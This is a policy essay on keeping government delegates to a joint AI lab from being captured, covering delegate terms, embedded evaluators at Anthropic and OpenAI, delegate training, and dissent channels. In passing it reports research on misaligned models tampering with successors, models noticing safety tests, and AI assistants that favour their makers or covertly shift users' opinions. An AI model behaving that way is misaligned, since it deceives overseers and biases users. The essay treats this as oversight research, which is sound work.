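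Governments should also coordinate when their delegates' terms end. If the seven countries that founded EFAI all appoint delegates for three-year terms when it opens in 2027, all seven seats will go to beginners in 2030. The lab's managers would then be the only people at meetings who remembered why the members had set a safety threshold. Giving some of the first delegates shorter or longer terms would spread out the changes.

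Experience may also lose value faster at an AI lab than at a bank or a nuclear plant. A resident inspector's knowledge of a reactor stays useful for years, while a delegate may find that the lab has replaced its models and tests within a year. Long terms would then preserve technical knowledge less well than the table suggests, unless delegates take refresher courses. Long terms would still preserve a delegate's memory of what staff promised and which of the staff's predictions came true.

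### Resident and visiting overseers

Resident overseers work on the premises of the organisation they oversee. They can hear about a problem before anyone writes a report on it, and can question the engineer who ran a test as well as the manager who summarised it. They also eat lunch with the staff and depend on their goodwill every day. Visiting overseers keep more distance from the staff, but see what the hosts have prepared for the visit.

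Bank regulators have not settled whether examiners should work inside the banks they supervise. In 2013, a group of international reviewers advised the OCC to move its examination teams out of the banks where practical. They thought examiners could "get stale" and become too familiar with a bank's middle managers. The OCC began doing so but reversed the plan in 2017 because its head considered it impractical. GAO found that the agency's risk officials had not formally analysed how the reversal might affect capture. In 2017, GAO reported that the Federal Reserve was increasingly moving staff off bank premises, partly to reduce the risk of cultural capture. The agencies had similar worries about similar banks, and neither decision came with a comparison of results.

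For AI labs, the argument for residence is stronger in one respect, because some dangers arise long before a model is ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may already be using a dangerous model internally before outsiders test the final version. A misaligned model, whose aims differ from its developers', might use that time to tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a test of the model alone cannot reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, though the argument about timing holds regardless of that interest.

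### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Six METR employees received workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

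METR had started work before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the study. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

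METR also criticised its host. In its August risk report, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

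A home government would want this kind of finding from its delegate, because it concerns a threshold and shows that the public account was more confident than the private one. The people who produced it had just spent 11 weeks working closely with the company's staff, and that did not stop METR from disagreeing in public.

The case is weaker evidence for residence than it looks. Anyone with both versions of the risk report could have calculated the 1.97 without being based at Anthropic, so access to a confidential document mattered more for that finding than daily contact. Residence may have helped more with the wider estimate of Anthropic's progress, which drew on interviews and internal data.

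Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR did a lighter review, working only from Anthropic's internal risk report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In the embedded assessment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

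Closer access shows the evaluator more secrets, so it can leave the public with conclusions it cannot check. METR was at least able to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Delegates to a joint lab need a stronger right, because their main audience is a government that helps pay for the lab. The lab's statutes should let them send confidential evidence to cleared officials at home without the managers' permission. A minister who receives only a delegate's conclusions cannot tell whether they are justified or the result of capture.

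Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people and close personal links to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges was writing in September, before METR published its criticism. That criticism answers part of the charge, but a company that invites an evaluator can still stop inviting it. Delegates would be more secure if the lab's statutes guaranteed their access.

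OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Having four assessors makes it less likely that one group's blind spot will decide the result, provided that their scopes overlap enough for them to check each other's judgment. METR works with both companies, so it can also compare them.

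By early December, the arrangement at OpenAI was only weeks old and METR's work at Anthropic had lasted less than four months. That is long enough to establish that a company will admit outside evaluators and that they can criticise it while they are there, but too short to reveal a gradual change in the evaluators' views. A supervisor at the New York Fed thought capture set in within three weeks, but Abecassis-style multinational labs and EFAI would expose delegates to the same staff for years. No second team judged the same confidential evidence independently, so no one knows what METR would have concluded from outside.

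Until there is better evidence, governments could have different people gather information and vote. The Federal Reserve does something similar with the largest banks, where the team assigned to a bank recommends its rating and a committee from across the system approves it. A country with two representatives could station one at the lab and keep the voting delegate at home, with regular visits to the lab and direct access to its documents. The resident representative could serve for three or four years and spend at least a week of each year with evaluators elsewhere.

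Smaller countries might share a resident to save money, but their delegates would then depend on one person's account. Two residents from different countries, who report separately before they compare notes, would reduce that dependence. The voting delegates should also be able to question the lab's engineers directly, because a captured resident could otherwise mislead a delegate who has never visited the lab.

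## Training delegates outside the lab

Delegates who can question the lab's engineers directly still have to know what to ask. The engineers could teach them, and many would do it well, but the delegates would learn the subject in the engineers' terms. A home government can avoid this by having people outside the lab train its delegates before their first visit. Early training also reduces the loss of knowledge when one delegate replaces another.

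### What delegates should be able to do

Delegates need to be able to read a report on a model, but they do not need to know how to build one. Suppose testers report that a model failed all 40 times they asked it to break into a protected computer network. A model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would still fail every time in about one of every 18 tests of 40 attempts. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A trained delegate would know to ask for this calculation and to ask whether the testers gave the model good tools and enough time.

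The delegate should then ask staff what result would have changed their conclusion. Staff might, for example, have decided beforehand that two successes would delay the release. If they cannot name any such result, the test probably played no part in the decision, and the delegate needs to find out what the decision was based on.

Delegates also have to trace each claim in a report to the test behind it, so that they do not count the same test more than once.

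Delegates should be able to name the main disagreements among experts outside the lab and give the best argument on each side. One disagreement is about how far to trust safety tests when a model may recognise them as tests. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports at least 23 answers in which two of Anthropic's models expressed suspicion that they were being tested. A delegate who has never heard of this problem is unlikely to ask whether the model behaves the same way in ordinary use.

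Trainers can check these skills by giving delegates a realistic report with planted flaws, such as a missing test or a conclusion that no result could have changed, and counting how many they find.

### A possible syllabus

| Subject | Induction (hours) | Yearly refresher (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| How labs build, test and release models | 24 | 6 |
| Reading evaluation reports, with the necessary statistics | 30 | 8 |
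| Tracing claims back to tests | 12 | 4 |
| Disagreements among outside experts | 20 | 8 |
| The home government's views on risk, and the delegate's legal powers | 10 | 2 |
| How capture happens, and how to use AI assistants | 8 | 2 |
| Mock release decisions and the exam | 16 | 10 |
| **Total** | **120** | **40** |

The induction would take three full-time weeks, and each refresher would take one. A delegate who serves for four years and takes three refreshers would spend 240 hours in training, or about six working weeks. These hours are a suggestion, because no study has established how much training a delegate needs.

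The largest share of the training goes to evaluation reports, since delegates will depend on them for most decisions. In the mock decisions, some participants should play staff who want to release a model, and one should be assigned to argue against them. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* lists such "devil's advocates" among the safeguards against capture. Delegates may find the role easier at a real meeting if they have practised it.

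The refresher has to cover what has changed at the lab since the last course, and it should include a new exam. A delegate who found eight of ten flaws at induction but only four a year later may have picked up the staff's habits, or may just be out of practice. The home government would want to know about the decline in either case.

### The judges who studied economics

The best evidence that a short course can change how officials decide comes from the American courts. From 1976 to 1998, the Law and Economics Center ran the Manne Economics Institute, a two-week economics course for federal judges. The center put the judges up at a beachside hotel and let them bring their families. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including many Democratic appointees.

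The main study of this course is *Ideas Have Consequences*, by Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), the newest version of which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They linked attendance records to published appeal court opinions and about a million criminal sentences. They measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, compared with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. This comparison is fairly strong because courts largely assign cases at random, and the organisers admitted judges in the order they applied.

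According to the October 2024 manuscript, judges voted against federal labour and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often after the course, or about half a standard deviation. Their opinions also used more economic language, by about 0.3 standard deviations overall and about half a standard deviation before 1987, when these ideas were newer. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and their sentences were about 20% longer.

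Some of these results are less secure than others. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, votes against the agencies followed a significant trend in the three years before the course, so some judges may have enrolled because their views were already changing. The trend disappears in several other versions, but Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out this explanation. Their method mainly captures the first few years after the course, and the effect on language faded in the long run. In the abstract of a 2022 version of the paper, they reported that judges became more lenient in antitrust cases. They call that evidence mixed in the 2024 manuscript and leave it out of the published abstract.

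The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to train delegates, because two weeks of teaching changed the votes of experienced judges with jobs for life. But they do not show that the judges' decisions got better. The judges ruled against the agencies more often, and whether that was an improvement depends on one's view of the agencies and of the economics.

The judges also seem to have learned concepts rather than methods. Their opinions contained no more statistical language after the course, and possibly less. A delegate could likewise return from training with the vocabulary of AI safety but no better able to question a test, which is a good reason to examine delegates on reports rather than ask them what they learned.

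They may have picked up their teachers' opinions too. The course did not emphasise criminal law, yet sentences became harsher. Prison sentences increased by 8 percentage points for non-drug crimes and by about 4 points for drug crimes, though the increase for drug crimes was not statistically significant. One of the lecturers, Milton Friedman, wanted to legalise recreational drugs, and Ash and colleagues think the difference arose because the course presented drug crimes as victimless.

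The organisers had invited both conservative and liberal economists. But George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that the liberals had to lecture on topics far from their specialities. A former director said that Paul Samuelson, the best-known liberal, usually talked about personal investment. A balanced list of lecturers is therefore not enough for delegates. A supporter and an opponent of publishing model weights should both speak on that question, for the same length of time.

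Ash and colleagues argue that economics persuaded the judges because it was rigorous and its teachers had academic reputations to protect, and that the judges would have seen through obvious propaganda. Delegates would probably respond to eminent AI researchers in the same way. The organisers also kept in touch with the judges by post and invited them to later events. If the lab or its friends ran the yearly refreshers, they could influence delegates for years, even if the induction had been balanced.

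### Training officials to use evidence

An experiment in Pakistan tested training in skills closer to those delegates need. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*) worked with an academy for high-ranking civil servants, whom they call deputy ministers. Some were chosen by lottery to receive a textbook on telling cause from correlation, and others received a self-help book. Both groups also watched lectures by their book's author, wrote essays and took part in a workshop.

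The officials later chose between two policies, treating children for intestinal worms and building computer labs in schools. They then read a summary of a randomised trial on the long-term effects of deworming and chose again. Among those who had studied cause and correlation, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%, while the other group showed no such shift. The trained officials who switched were those who had underestimated deworming's benefits, which is how people should respond to new evidence. The training also made officials willing to pay more for randomised trials and half as much for correlational data.

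These officials learned to give strong evidence more weight than weak evidence. However, the researchers measured whether they would follow a sound trial, and a delegate will more often need to notice that an impressive report is unsound. Training that only taught delegates to respect tests could make them easier for staff to persuade.

A course about AI can also make officials more or less favourable to it, depending on what it teaches. In *AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), AI workshops affected how willing senior Pakistani officials were to adopt AI and how much money they put into digitisation, and training in "AI fairness activism" reduced both. A government that commissions a course is therefore partly choosing what its delegates will think, even if it only means to inform them.

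### Finding independent trainers

Many of the people who understand frontier AI well enough to teach it have worked for an AI lab, received money or computing time from one, or hope to join one. So delegates trained outside the lab could still absorb the industry's outlook from their teachers. Moss and Carpenter describe a similar danger, drawing on Luigi Zingales's work on whether special interests have captured academic economists. If an industry captures the profession that regulators rely on for advice, it can influence the regulators without approaching them.

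AI companies have already begun to train officials. Alibaba Cloud, whose parent company develops the Qwen models, helps run a programme for senior public servants in Pakistan, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector*. The programme aims to speed up the use of AI in government, which is a legitimate goal for a supplier but a poor basis for training overseers.

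Universities have classrooms, examiners and experts in statistics, computer security and risk. Their researchers can criticise AI companies in public, as Finke and Casper did from ETH Zürich, Harvard and MIT. But many university AI groups depend on industry for grants or access to models, and their students often go on to work at labs. Few academics have seen how a company trains its largest models, so most may have to teach it from published accounts.

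Government AI security institutes, such as the one in the United Kingdom, can teach from evaluations they have run. They answer to a government, but they recruit from the same small field as the labs and depend on companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. They also share staff with universities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has eight authors, of whom five have posts at the UK institute and three of those five are also at the University of Oxford. A government that hired one trainer from the institute and one from Oxford might get two people from the same research group.

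A technical unit in the home government would know best what ministers want from a delegate, and could use confidential material from the lab in its exercises. It would also be the hardest option to staff, because it would compete with the labs for the same people while offering public-sector pay. Returning delegates could fill some of the posts, although any who had been captured would be training new delegates. The unit should be outside the ministry that sponsors the lab, so that it has no stake in defending the project.

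There is little public information on how many trainers any of these bodies could spare, but the job is fairly small. If EFAI's seven founding countries each sent two delegates, all 14 could take one induction together. The induction would need 140 hours of teaching, counting a second teacher for the 20 hours on expert disagreements, and each refresher would need 48. Finding enough trainers is therefore less difficult than ensuring they are independent. Seven separate inductions would take 980 hours of teaching, but would prevent a mistake or bias in one course from reaching every delegate.

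A sensible compromise would be to share the technical modules and have each government arrange its own teaching on disputed questions. The home government's unit would write the exam, a university would teach statistics, and a security institute would supply practice evaluations. A country without such an institute could borrow trainers from another member.

Trainers should disclose any jobs, job applications, shares, grants or computing time that have connected them to an AI lab in perhaps the past five years. A government that excluded everyone with such a tie might be left with nobody who has seen a frontier model in development. It could instead exclude people with current ties to the joint lab and pair former insiders with trainers without industry ties. Organisations that campaign against AI development also have a view to promote, so their staff should make the same disclosures.

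### Learning from AI assistants

Delegates will probably also learn from AI assistants, whatever course their government arranges. Those who are too embarrassed to ask staff what a statistical term means can ask an assistant at any hour. But a company with an interest in the answer, or the joint lab itself, may have trained that assistant.

Finke and Casper tested whether models are lenient towards the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable the answers were. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 is the maximum, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism. These effects are too small for a user to notice in a single conversation.

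For the four companies with a clear bias, the newest models were the least biased. This may be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended the bias.

A delegate might also ask an assistant to judge test results. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from an older Claude model than to those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent did the reverse in one of two sets of answers. The agents mostly did not tell the user that the labels had affected their marks. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

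Betley and colleagues call many of the biases they found small, and OpenAI's models showed no bias when asked for forecasts about AI companies. The researchers also warn against using the results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. Still, a delegate who asks the joint lab's assistant to compare its model with a competitor's should first remove the names.

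Other experiments have measured whether AI systems can change what people think. Hackenburg and colleagues had people in the UK discuss a policy by text message with either an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, some of them world champions, raised it by about 8. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

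The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders therefore seems to come largely from supplying a lot of information quickly, which is also what a delegate wants from an assistant. The advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. This is a modest reason for delegates to complete the induction before relying on an assistant.

An assistant can also influence people who have not asked for its opinion. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences, and the participants' own attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither of the two interventions they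 tried had reduced the shift. A delegate who drafts reports to the home government with the lab's assistant could be influenced in a similar way.

Warnings about bias can make people harder to persuade in conversation, but they can also make people resist good information. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. The researchers told it to be truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold, yet it was less persuasive when people had read a warning that it was politically biased. Delegates who learn to distrust every assistant could likewise dismiss a correct explanation.

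None of these experiments involved officials learning a technical subject over months. Most participants were members of the public who took part in short sessions on political questions, and in the persuasion studies the researchers had told the AI system to persuade or had given it a bias. An assistant that only answers a delegate's questions may have much less effect. But a delegate might use one every day for four years, and few people start with firm views on AI testing. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that people with strong opinions were the most likely to resist a chatbot that argued from values it had not disclosed.

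The evidence is strong enough to justify some rules that take little effort to follow. Delegates should not use the joint lab's model to learn about the lab or to draft reports on it. They should write down their own answer to an important question before asking models from at least two companies. Finke and Casper give similar advice to journalists and researchers. Two models may have been trained on much the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and delegates still need to read the original sources. They should enter confidential documents only into a system that their home government runs on its own computers.

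### A shared profession of overseers

Training could also give delegates the kind of professional identity that seems to keep other overseers from becoming lenient. This is an inference from other settings, because no study has tested whether a joint course creates such an identity among officials from different countries.

Swiss officer trainees' trust in their own platoons suggests that training together can create a bond quickly. The American judges came from courts across the country, and the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg credited their economics course with improving relations among them. Training can affect values as well as knowledge. *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) found that teaching junior officials in Pakistan about the usefulness of empathy raised a measure of their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations.

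A delegates' course might build a professional identity by having participants do an overseer's work together. A Finnish and an Italian delegate could examine the same flawed report separately and then compare what they missed. The group could write a short code of practice, with rules such as never accepting a safety claim without asking which test supports it. Delegates could review one another's reports during the year and reread the code before each release decision, since auditors' professional identity seemed to help only when something had just reminded them of it.

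A close group of delegates could develop its own groupthink, and members might hesitate to challenge a weak argument if doing so would embarrass a friend from another country. The code should therefore make disagreement part of the job. Trainers could support this by grading delegates on the flaws they find in each other's reasoning as well as in the lab's.

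## Giving dissent a route to decision-makers

Delegates who have learned to disagree still need a way to reach ministers. Suppose six of a lab's seven delegates want to release a model and the seventh thinks the safety tests were too easy. The seventh can vote against the release but will lose. The other six governments may hear only that the release passed by six votes to one, and the seventh delegate's own minister may hear nothing if an official at the ministry considers the matter closed.

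Lab employees need a route to the delegates. Engineers will often have argued about a proposal for weeks before the delegates see it, and managers will have settled the argument, so the delegates hear only one view. An engineer who lost the argument may know which test nobody ran, but can't easily tell the delegates if every message goes through the managers who decided against them.

A dissent channel is a formal route by which a minority view reaches senior decision-makers, who must answer it. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 comparison of six American agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found that some channels only make leaders aware of an objection, while others lead to an investigation and a conclusion. The State Department has the best-known channel for reporting dissent, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one of the main channels for resolving it.

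### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats gained a formal right to dissent in February 1971, during the Vietnam War, and the State Department officially created the Dissent Channel in April 1972, according to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. US citizens employed directly by the department can write to the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff without a supervisor's approval, and the staff passes the message to a small group of senior officials. The staff has two working days to acknowledge the message and normally 30 to 60 days to reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*. Nobody has to rule on whether the dissenter is right. The rules forbid retaliation, and the department's inspector general investigates complaints about it.

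Diplomats rarely use the channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files and an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. Diplomats sent only two in 2000, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011).

A low number of dissent messages is hard to interpret. When the number fell to five in one year under President Reagan, many diplomats said they were afraid to use the channel. The official in charge of personnel replied that the decline might be a sign of success, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reports.

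Few successes are publicly known. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes objected to the confusing way the department divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and his message reportedly led its leaders to reconsider. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, told POGO he could not recall getting a formal reply. Much later, he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

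Berndt and Holzer say that recent dissents have led to new policies and changed existing ones. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and outsiders cannot check the claim because the messages are still classified. Even a message that fails to change a policy may affect how leaders approach the same problem years later, an effect that a count of reversed decisions would leave out.

Some dissenters have faced retaliation for using the channel. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia whose messages had criticised the Australian government. The board removed several poor ratings from his file, but he had already been pushed into retirement, and the ambassador kept his post for three more years. In the 1990s the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to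 disagree with her about a visa. She received a formal reprimand but kept her job. POGO learned of two complaints from 2014 and 2015, which the inspector general did not substantiate.

The channel still exists, at least on paper. A May 2026 version of the State Department's manual refers to it. But training for new employees no longer mentions it, according to AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, which summarises a New York Times report.

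Diplomats also have less protection if they speak up. Their professional association lost its bargaining rights under the Trump administration (Kelemen, 2025, *Survey finds low morale among U.S. diplomats after sweeping job cuts*). In the association's survey of more than 2,100 diplomats, nearly a third had reconsidered their career plans that year, and fear of retaliation was among their reasons (AFSA, *New Report Finds U.S. Foreign Service at a Breaking Point*). The survey was voluntary (Axios, 2025, *Dangerously low*), so unhappy diplomats may have been more likely to answer.

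In October 2026, The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate reports that diplomats up for promotion had been asked how they voted (*The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, 2026). The department denies the reports. It does not routinely publish how many people use the Dissent Channel, so this evidence doesn't show how many have used it since 2025. But it suggests that a government can weaken a channel without abolishing it, by no longer telling people about it or by making them fear for their careers.

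### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The NRC created its programme for differing professional opinions in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Unlike the State Department, it has to decide what to do about each objection it accepts. Until an overhaul in March 2026, the process worked as follows, according to a directive from the NRC (2023):

1. An employee or contractor who disagreed with an established position first tried to settle the matter informally. If that failed, they filed a written objection that explained what could go wrong and proposed alternatives.
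2. A programme manager had ten business days to decide whether the objection qualified.
3. A panel, normally of three people, investigated. One member came from a list that the dissenter could supply. The panel agreed a summary of the issues with the dissenter and aimed to report within 75 business days. It was not supposed to consider the dissenter's motives or qualifications.
4. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that had issued the disputed document, aimed to decide within another 30 business days and had to give written reasons. The panel's advice was not binding.
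5. An employee, but not a contractor, could appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to its commissioners.

Dissenters could keep their identities confidential by having a manager file the objection for them, but the programme did not accept anonymous objections. Employees still had to carry out decisions they had opposed.

A dissenter at the NRC therefore got an investigation and a reasoned answer, which the Dissent Channel does not promise. But the person who answered often ran the office that had made the disputed decision. At a joint AI lab, the equivalent would be the head of the testing team ruling on a complaint about the tests.

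The process was also slow, with targets of 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in total. In 2017, after an emergency diesel generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, the NRC let the plant run one reactor for up to 62 days without that generator. Staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval (Lochbaum 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). The recommended time for such a case was 120 days at the time, so the 62 days could run out long before anyone ruled on the objection.

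A separate process called non-concurrence lets NRC staff object while a decision is still in draft. From 2010 to 2018 they used it almost 15 times a year, compared with just over three for differing professional opinions, according to POGO. Non-concurrence is a simpler procedure, which may explain part of the difference, but an objection is also more useful before a decision than after it, especially at a lab that publishes model weights, where an objection after release would be almost useless.

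The NRC has studied retaliation more openly than the State Department. Its internal study, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports that 77% of employees thought it was safe to speak up in 2015, up from 45% in 1998. But about a third thought that using either dissent process harmed a person's career, and about half did not know whether it did. In 2010 the inspector general confirmed that several people received lower performance ratings soon after filing a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filing was the reason.

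Many dissenters who answered the agency's surveys believed they had suffered for it, for instance by being excluded from work activities. The surveys covered few people, and some dissenters may have blamed their objection for an unrelated setback. The NRC concluded that the data did not show that reprisal was pervasive. It added that a perception of reprisal can be as damaging as actual reprisal, because colleagues who hear about it may keep quiet.

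In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for resolving a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. It also aims to finish a non-concurrence, which used to take 59 business days, in 11 to 15. Staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and work on the case full time. Two trials of the new non-concurrence process averaged 7.5 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

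A joint AI lab would need that kind of speed, since a release may be only weeks away. But the change came from a law and a presidential order meant to make the agency more efficient, and two quick trials cannot show that the reviews are as thorough as before. The safety ranking is a particular risk because dissenters often object when colleagues have underestimated a danger, and an official who shares the colleagues' view may rank the objection as unimportant.

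### Carmen Segarra and the New York Fed

Carmen Segarra's case suggests what can happen when an overseer has no trusted route to decision-makers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 and assigned her to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

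Segarra said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her because she refused. The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its supervision and said it dismissed her solely because of her performance. Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts.

In one of Segarra's secret recordings, made the week before her dismissal, her boss repeatedly tried to persuade her to drop the finding. She offered to go over her evidence with more senior officials and said she would accept being overruled once she had submitted the finding. The recording supports her account of the pressure, but it does not settle why the New York Fed fired her or whether her reading of Goldman's policies was right.

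Segarra sued in 2013, and a federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014. The law she relied on protected employees who reported a possible violation of a law or regulation, and the judge ruled that the Fed's guidance on conflicts of interest was neither. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015, so no court decided whether the New York Fed had retaliated against her.

With a dissent channel, Segarra could have submitted her finding to someone outside her chain of command, and her boss could have attached his reasons for disagreeing. Beim had advised the New York Fed to do much of this in 2009, when he urged it to reward disagreement. The bank had some internal channels, but employees interviewed for a 2016 report by the Fed's inspector general doubted that these were independent or that anyone would act on a concern. In 2017 the Fed was developing a separate channel at each of its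 regional banks, according to POGO.

### Appointed critics and real dissenters

A lab's members might hope to avoid such conflicts by appointing a permanent devil's advocate to argue against every proposal. The delegates would then always hear an objection, and nobody would have to risk their career to raise one.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Brown and Rogers tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement. They compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which one person argued for it as a devil's advocate. They tried three versions of the role, in which the others either did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, knew that the person believed the argument, or knew that the person did not.

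Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. Even devil's advocates who believed what they were arguing had less effect once the others saw them as playing a role. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

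Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found a similar difference in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three and let them choose what further information to read about a business decision. Groups whose members all preferred the same option mostly looked for information that supported it. A member who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

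These were short experiments in which nobody's career was at stake, so they cannot show how delegates would treat the same critic after two years. A permanent contrarian would probably lose influence as the others learned to expect an objection to everything. The role could also do harm if delegates came to believe they had considered the other side because someone had been assigned to argue it.

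An appointed critic may still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that groups using a devil's advocate did better than those that received only an expert's recommendation. Delegates could look first for someone who really disagrees, such as the engineer who lost the argument inside the lab, and ask that person to present the case. If they can't find anyone, delegates could take turns as the appointed critic.

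### Legal protection for lab employees

An engineer will hesitate to present that case if the lab can fire them for it. In the European Union, the main protection is the Whistleblower Directive of 2019. It covers employees, contractors, trainees and former staff who report breaches of EU law in certain fields and have reasonable grounds to believe their reports are true. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

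Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go directly to a public authority. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected AI company employees who report violations of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Act protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking.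 Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report.

Both laws leave a gap like the one that defeated Segarra's lawsuit. An engineer who thinks a test was too easy may not be able to name a law the lab has broken or show that a catastrophe could follow. The gap may be wider at a European research lab, because the AI Act largely exempts research and the testing of models before they go on the market. Engineers could therefore have the least protection before release, when raising a concern is most useful.

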